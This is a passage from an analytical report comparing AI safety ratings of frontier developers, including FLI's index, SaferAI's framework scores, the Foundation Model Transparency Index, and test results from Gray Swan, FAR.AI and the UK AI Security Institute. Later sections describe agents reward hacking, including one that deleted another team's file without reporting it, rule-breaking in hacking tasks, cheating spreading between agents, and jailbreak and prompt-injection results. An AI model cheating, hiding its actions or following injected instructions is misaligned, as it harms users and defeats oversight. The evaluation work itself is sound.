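The report is also inconsistent in two places, though neither affects the scores. OpenAI has a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text that introduces the results, perhaps because somebody rounded 2.28 to the nearest letter. The report also says that no company "exceeds C-" in Existential Safety, which is true but suggests that at least one company got a C-, when the best grade was a D+. FLI's web version repeats the phrase among its key findings.

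### Why most scores fell in 2026

Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower in 2026 and only Meta scored higher. The average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because DeepSeek's score dropped by 0.55 and xAI's by 0.52, while the top three companies' scores barely changed.

New indicators are an obvious suspect. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had seven indicators in Current Harms. For 2026 FLI added one on serious incidents and how companies respond to them, and one on military use, a topic it had also covered in 2024. If these had caused the decline, we should see it in Current Harms. Comparing the letters shows something else:

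| Domain | Companies that rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential Safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information Sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Grades fell mainly in three domains where FLI had kept the same indicators. The new indicators may have held down some grades in Current Harms, perhaps those of OpenAI or xAI, but they explain little of the overall decline. Meta, the only company that rose overall, dropped from D+ to D- in Current Harms.

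The panel also changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, Robert Trager joined, and six reviewers stayed. Even this small change could easily account for OpenAI's loss of 0.03 points. If six people grade a domain and one of them gives a C where a predecessor gave a B, the domain score falls by a sixth of a point and the overall score by 0.028.

It's a poor explanation for DeepSeek's fall, however. Suppose every reviewer graded every domain, and the six who stayed gave DeepSeek the same grades both times. For its score to fall from 1.02 to 0.47, the two who left must have given it an average above 2.4, better than a C+, while the six who stayed gave it an average of no more than 0.55. Such a split is hard to believe, but nobody outside FLI can check, because it keeps individual grades confidential.

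The survey may have mattered more. xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026, and its score fell, while Meta did the reverse and its score rose. Answering earns some credit directly and also gives reviewers facts they would otherwise lack. But DeepSeek answered in neither year, so the survey can't explain its lower score. The reviewers may have become stricter. In 2026 their grading sheets set out the new American state laws on frontier AI alongside the European code of practice, and a company with no published safety policy may have looked worse by comparison. A change in score is therefore weak evidence that a company has become more or less careful.

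### What the reviewers found

In Risk Assessment, the reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were well ahead of the rest, and two of them said OpenAI tested for the broadest set of risks. But no company had put the model FLI examined through a human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost no company let a truly independent body review its tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had tested its model only after it had been used broadly inside the company, so they could not have caught a problem that appeared during that period. One reviewer accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives". The report calls this a safety-washing criticism, because the companies differ only slightly on the largest risks.

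The Current Harms domain combines test results with real events, and the two often conflict. OpenAI did well on the tests, but reviewers also considered a lawsuit over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, whose family alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. xAI received a failing grade, largely because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

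Without fixed weights, reviewers can count an indicator for one company and not mention it for others, as happened with military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral also seek it. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They cited a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but also gave the company credit for refusing domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

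Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though it had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause in the meantime. One reviewer said that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, with clearer definitions and provision for outside reviews. When grades are averaged, credit for detail from other reviewers can outweigh one reviewer's serious objection. A company can then weaken its most important promise and still gain marks for a fuller document, which is a problem if ratings are meant to discourage safety-washing.

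Existential Safety was the weakest domain. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the others for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A company might spot a dangerous tendency but have no reliable way to remove it.

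In Governance & Accountability, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers thought several companies' records were worse than their policies. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. Information Sharing had the highest grades, but reviewers contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's behaviour towards proposed safety laws.

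### What the panel cannot see

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, its grading sheet on the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul lists Anthropic as having put most of its safety framework into operation. The source is Anthropic's answer to the survey, which reviewers can discount but can't check.

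FLI also says it is difficult to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Companies rarely reveal how well they protect their model weights against theft, so FLI looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead. Holmström and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only measurable work applies directly to the index.

All nine companies scored higher in Information Sharing than their average across the other five domains, so disclosure raised every company's total. Mistral's only grade above an F was its D- in this domain. Rewarding openness makes sense because outsiders can't criticise practices that companies don't disclose, but it also makes publishing new documents the quickest way to a better grade.

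### Credit for cooperating with the publisher

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern FLI's own projects, and one of these records whether a company answered the survey. In 2024, FLI applied a fixed penalty, taking one grade step off the transparency domain of any company that chose not to engage. This lowered the company's overall score by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 points. FLI explained that it used the penalty to encourage participation and recognise the value of being open about safety. In 2026, the reviewers decided for themselves how much credit to give a company for answering.

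FLI treats the response as a success. Its December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the participation of five companies a "win for transparency". Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first, and that the number now taking part "shows that they care". It does suggest that some companies care about the grade, but they may care less about the practices behind it, since filling in a questionnaire takes very little effort.

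The other indicator records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter that FLI organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI says that endorsing the letter is a public commitment to restraint, especially when a company's leaders sign. Peng Zhang, Z.ai's chief executive, signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

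The survey at least gives the public information it can use. Endorsing the letter is closer to agreeing with FLI's politics, since a developer could consider a ban unwise and still test its models carefully. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, more than OpenAI needed to keep its C+. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the letter, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

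A broader worry is that FLI is a campaign group. Axios pointed out that FLI has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, leaves the scoring to them, and publishes the evidence they use. But it also chooses the reviewers, the indicators and what goes into the grading sheets.

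We can test part of this worry by removing Existential Safety, the domain closest to FLI's campaigning. If we average the other five letter grades, the top four companies and the bottom three stay in the same order, and only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. The panel's outlook may lead it to grade every company lower than other experts would, but it probably has little effect on which companies come first and last.

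### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. Anyone can download Mistral's open-weight models, and the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on that power. The company said FLI's framework doesn't suit its approach, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV.

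Mistral has a point on some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A developer that gives away the weights can hardly prevent this. FLI's reviewers see it as a real danger and criticised Meta for it in 2024, so a low mark on this indicator reflects a disagreement about whether open release is safe.

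Most of the index doesn't depend on that disagreement. A company with open models can still test them for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Testing before release should matter even more to such a company, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Mistral promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but had not done so when FLI collected its evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both ranked above xAI.

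Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. Mistral may do safety work that it hasn't disclosed and that the panel had no way to discover, in which case its F is too harsh.

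## Scoring published documents: SaferAI, the Stanford transparency index and others

SaferAI and the Stanford-led team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index rely less on expert opinion than the AI Safety Index does. Both check a company's public information against a long list of criteria and add up the results, though SaferAI now looks only at the company's safety framework. Anyone with the same documents can check the scoring, which isn't possible with FLI's confidential grades.

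### From a framework to a score

SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which have spent decades learning to manage rare disasters. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, apply 65 of these criteria to twelve companies. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

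| Dimension | What SaferAI looks for |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds dangers, including new ones, and works out how they could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it will accept, and how it would measure whether a model is too dangerous or a safeguard too weak |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, and checks that they still work |
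| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders |

Much of the checklist is based on an if-then rule. A company should set a measurable level of danger, such as a certain success rate at hacking tasks, and a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often users get round them. If a model reaches the danger level and the safeguards can't meet their standard, the company should stop development or hold back the model until they do.

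SaferAI's researchers score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, and 50 percent means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others check it for consistency.

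One criterion is risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. To score well, a company has to set a clear limit for every type of risk its framework covers, though it can describe a scenario instead of giving a number. Meta listed the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and scored 75 percent. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for losing control of a model, so it scored 50 percent. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and declined to set any limit for models that act against their developers' wishes. It scored 10 percent.

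Despite its 75 percent, Meta scored only 22 percent for risk tolerance as a whole, because it didn't say how probable a disaster would have to be before it became unacceptable, or explain how it chose its limits.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, includes the weights for another part of the checklist. Anthropic scored 50 percent for covering known risks and 10 percent for explaining why it had left others out. The two criteria count equally, so the average is 30 percent. This part makes up 40 percent of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so it gave Anthropic 30 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 3 points overall. Anthropic could have earned another 4.5 points, more than the gap between it and OpenAI, by writing a few good paragraphs that fully explained why it had left those risks out.

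### Three rounds of scores

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, grading companies' risk management out of 5. xAI came last, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. A grade above 4 counted as "strong", and SaferAI said in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every company was still far from that level.

By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the second round, SaferAI had moved to percentages and the 65 criteria. It scored five companies in that round and twelve in the later study:

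| Company | July 2025 | Twelve-company study | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | – | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
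| Amazon | – | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | – | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | – | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | – | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind to take second place. SaferAI had changed what it counted as well as the scale, so these results don't show that either company became less careful. In 2024 it gave credit for anything a company had published, including research papers and the system cards that report a model's safety tests. From 2025 it counted only the framework. SaferAI reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once, and that counting other documents would favor companies that publish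 a lot. A developer with a large research department could therefore lose points without changing its practices.

The July 2025 scores are easier to compare with the later study because SaferAI kept its method the same, but small differences still mean little. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33 percent in July to 23 percent in the study, although Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks in the meantime. The score seems to have fallen because the researchers read the same text more strictly. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent.

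G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and discloses this in the study. This is a conflict of interest, and it also shows that a company can improve its score considerably by taking advice on what to write from people who know the checklist well.

### If every company copied the best

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Companies could therefore reach roughly that level by copying one another, but to go higher, one of them would have to promise something that none of the twelve has promised yet.

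None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. Nine score zero on finding previously unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three score at most 10 percent. On safeguards against losing control of a model, the median score is 6 percent, and the leading companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

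AI companies would gain most from copying one another on governance, where the best existing promises combined would score 75 percent and the median score is 20 percent. Only Anthropic clearly describes a senior executive responsible for risk, and only G42 has a full management committee for it. Banks and nuclear operators have long had both, so an AI company could adopt them without inventing anything. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the best existing promises combined would score only 39 percent. Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and proving that a safeguard keeps a model below that level, may require methods that don't exist yet.

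Some of the best promises come from companies that aren't at the frontier. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. The frontier developers could learn from this, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies whose models aren't very dangerous can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

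### Promises and practice

Outsiders can use a framework score to see what a company has committed to do and how much freedom it has kept. No company scores above 50 percent on pausing, for example. OpenAI says it will halt development if a model reaches its highest danger level, but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision almost entirely to xAI.

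These scores can't measure whether a company keeps its promises. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A careful developer that publishes little would also score worse than it deserves, as it would in FLI's index.

The scores also do not measure whether a promise is any good. A company can earn points for defining the level at which a model becomes too dangerous, even if it sets the level so high that no model will reach it in time. It can earn points for hiring auditors who know too little to find anything. On the risk tolerance criterion, a company prepared to accept a million deaths could score as well as one prepared to accept ten, if it stated its limit clearly.

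The law is starting to make these documents more binding. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although lawyers don't yet know exactly what counts as a violation. A detailed framework is now better evidence of intent, because breaking it can lead to a fine. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". The law therefore discourages the firm commitments that SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rewards in its scores, and a few percentage points may not matter much to a company's lawyers.

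SaferAI lowered companies' scores when they withdrew commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and said it would notify the police immediately in some emergencies. In the August version of these commitments, it said only that it "may" show outsiders its unredacted publications and "may" notify the police. SaferAI then lowered xAI's scores for outside checks and emergency procedures.

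SaferAI took points off for three changes Google DeepMind made to its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The first two made the framework vaguer. The older version named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, and the newer one refers to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind had also said that a model would be too dangerous if it could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It now compares the speed with unspecified "historical rates". The third change added a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals don't apply similar ones.

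These retreats barely changed the overall scores. Google DeepMind stayed at 20 percent and xAI fell from 18 to 16, partly because both companies' scores for identifying risks rose at the same time. FLI's panel had the same problem when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. SaferAI at least publishes a separate score for each promise, so readers can find the one that changed. Its study scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before that withdrawal, so the 34 percent applies to a version Anthropic has since replaced.

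A detailed promise can therefore become a liability. If a company weakens the promise, its score falls and critics can quote the deleted sentence. A company that was vague from the start keeps the same low score, and nobody accuses it of retreating. A rater could correct this by recording the reasons for each change as well as its size. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether those two companies learned something or just wanted more freedom.

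### A rubric and a scoreboard

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed grading these documents before SaferAI did. It sets out seven criteria, 21 indicators and six grades, and one of its stated purposes is to promote a race to the top. The criteria cover broad qualities such as robustness. The paper suggests how governments, researchers or others could use the rubric, but doesn't grade any company. A developer can learn more about what to change from SaferAI's narrower questions, but may also find them easier to satisfy with a well-chosen paragraph.

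The website AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies on their practices and research as well as their frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27 percent, Google DeepMind 21 percent, OpenAI 17 percent and Meta 5 percent. xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek each received 3 percent or less.

The site weighted its categories according to its view of where the danger lies, giving 27 percent of the total to testing models for dangerous abilities and 21 percent to preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Anthropic ranked first with 27 points, about 21 of them from testing and support for safety research. Protection against the outcomes that worry safety researchers most contributed very little to its ranking, since it scored 3 percent on preventing scheming and 3 percent on preparing for the most serious security threats.

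### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. They cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

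| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Who prepared the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six |

In 2023, the companies together satisfied 82 of the 100 indicators, but no single company satisfied more than 54. As with SaferAI's 54 percent, companies could have improved a lot by copying each other. They had much more room to do so here, perhaps because disclosing a fact is easier than inventing a way to control a dangerous model.

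For the second edition, the team asked 19 companies to report on themselves, and 14 agreed, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of the 21-point rise in the average score. These disclosures accounted for about half of the points received by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

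Some of the new facts were trivial, as when companies explained that they hadn't used human workers to create training data. But several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. The transparency index rates disclosure itself, so the 2024 rise in scores was a real change in conduct, whereas filling in SaferAI's checklist would only change a document. Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that some companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports.

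After the earlier improvement, the average score fell by 17 points in the December 2025 edition, but the team had rewritten the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The team wanted disclosures to be useful to readers, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). New indicators covered computing power used in experiments, overlap between training data and test questions, and sales to governments.

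The list of companies also changed. DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were included for the first time. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both stopped submitting reports, so the team collected their information itself. Mistral lost 37 points, but Anthropic lost only 5. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14 even though both submitted reports, so their losses must come from harder questions, less disclosure, or both.

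At least some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, when the index still covered all three. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. But AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66 over the same period, and IBM and Writer raised their scores between 2024 and 2025 despite the harder indicators.

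IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition, but it doesn't mean IBM is the safest developer. Only ten of the 2025 indicators directly concern a model's risks and the safeguards built into it, so a company could miss all ten and still score 90. A few others are relevant to safety, such as protection for whistleblowers, but many cover topics like water use, the cost of training or payments for licensed data.

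Five of the largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the index. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, the index can push a company to catch up with its peers, but it gives no company a reason to move ahead of them, which a race to the top requires.

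Five middling scores in a single edition are weak evidence for this. The companies may all withhold the same information, especially about training data and computing power, because rivals could use it. IBM has less to lose from disclosure because it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

Corporate customers might reward openness, since the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it finished in the middle with the rest of the Forum.

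## Testing the models themselves, and whether the ratings agree

To raise its score on a test of its models, a developer has to change the models, or at least how they behave under test, whereas it can raise a score based on its documents by writing better ones. MLCommons has graded models by testing them since December 2024, and several other groups now publish their own results. The newest ranking comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes it will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's report on the launch.

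### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result. They keep the test items private to keep them out of developers' training data. Some benchmarks measure how well a model refuses to help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, behave while working for a user.

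The results that drew most attention concern reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has scored 20 models, including these:

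| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
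| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate might be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The averages can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent, and that average would be of little use to a customer whose work resembles that scenario.

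The order changes on another benchmark, which tests indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google DeepMind made the model that cheated most, but its Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single grade for Google DeepMind would depend heavily on how the benchmarks were weighted.

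Readers also need to know how many attempts a figure allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse have a 1.4 percent chance of failing within one attempt. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For fifteen attempts, that is about 19 percent at Astra's rate and about 62 percent at 6.2 percent, Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological misuse. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and some requests may never work, but Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. In a public contest it ran in November 2026, only 2.8 percent of attempts broke a model's safeguards, but with 5.7 million attempts, that came to 157,308 breaks.

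### Who pays the tester

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it rates. Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors in May 2026. At the time, Link's (2026) *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and said that 11 recent system cards cited its work. Madrona, one of the investors, also lists Amazon and Google DeepMind as customers in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have sponsored one of Gray Swan's contests, according to the company's *Latest News*. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

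Gray Swan put OpenAI first, and one of Gray Swan's founders is a director of OpenAI, which looks bad. But the results don't follow Gray Swan's business interests very closely. Google DeepMind is a customer and made the model with the worst reward-hacking score. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, although Nvidia is developing 12 further benchmarks with Gray Swan.

Gray Swan's customers may learn how to do well on its tests. Link says developers have built Gray Swan's benchmarks into their pre-release safety checks. Even if the public tracker uses different questions, a developer that has worked with Gray Swan for a year knows what kind of scenario its researchers like to write, and could do better than an equally careful rival that has never hired them. Gray Swan also rates its own work. On 2 December it added a prompt injection result for a version of Nvidia's model labelled with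 the name of a Gray Swan product, Cygnet.

### Other tests of safeguards

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published a narrower ranking in July 2026. It tested whether attackers could find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable trick that makes a model answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. As FAR.AI (2026) explained in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them all on each of four models:

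| Model | From random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

The cost column has an advantage over a percentage because it estimates how much trouble an attacker would have. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum, since it used only known techniques, and a better-funded attacker might still break the two models that withstood them. It also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore protect the public much less than they would if Google DeepMind and xAI matched them.

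A model could get a perfect score on FAR.AI's test by refusing every request. To account for this, Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,010 harmful requests with a similar harmless one. It publishes separate scores for risky answers and for refusals of harmless requests, so a developer can't hide that its model is overcautious.

### When a safety test measures ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about tests like these, asking whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark is safer or just more capable. A truthfulness benchmark, for example, might mostly reward knowing more facts. A developer that trained a bigger model for commercial reasons could then present its higher score as progress on safety.

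To check, the researchers measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed general capability across dozens of models. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models nearly always get better safety scores, and a correlation near 0 means that capability is almost no help in predicting the safety score. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the computing power used in training, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The paper proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can measurably separate from general progress.

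A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. People benefit from a more truthful model whatever the cause, and the richest developers may spend more on both capability and safety, which would make the two rise together even if the safety work mattered. But a high score on such a benchmark can't show that the developer made any special effort on safety, which is what a race to the top is supposed to reward.

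This criticism mostly doesn't apply to FAR.AI's results. Two of the four models had no universal jailbreaks and the others had hundreds. Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain that gap, because all four were leading products in mid-2026 and some developers had built defences that others hadn't.

The reward-hacking scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so some of the improvement might have come with general progress. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. Their cheating may also be harder to catch. If a test misses it, a more capable model can get a lower reward-hacking score without being more honest.

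### What a low cheating score leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got quite different results. It gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could touch, and counted how often they broke the rules to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

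Anthropic therefore did better than OpenAI in AISI's tests and worse in Gray Swan's. The models were different, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. With 475 runs, a rate near 10 percent has a margin of error of almost three percentage points. That could explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but not the one between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4.

The tasks probably matter too. Gray Swan sets ordinary jobs, while AISI sets hard problems that a model may fail to solve honestly. Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Anthropic has warned that one model may score better than another in its own tests partly because its researchers hadn't found the situation most likely to make the better-scoring model fail. It also says that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

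Testing agents one at a time misses cheating that spreads between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The habit also carried over to new tasks started with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't.

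In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A model that cheats in 1 percent of solo runs may therefore cheat much more often when its developer runs hundreds of copies together.

### Do the raters agree?

If ratings measured the same underlying carefulness, different raters should put companies in roughly the same order. Three of them scored the same five companies in the middle of 2025. Ranking those five alone gives:

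| Company | SaferAI | FLI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

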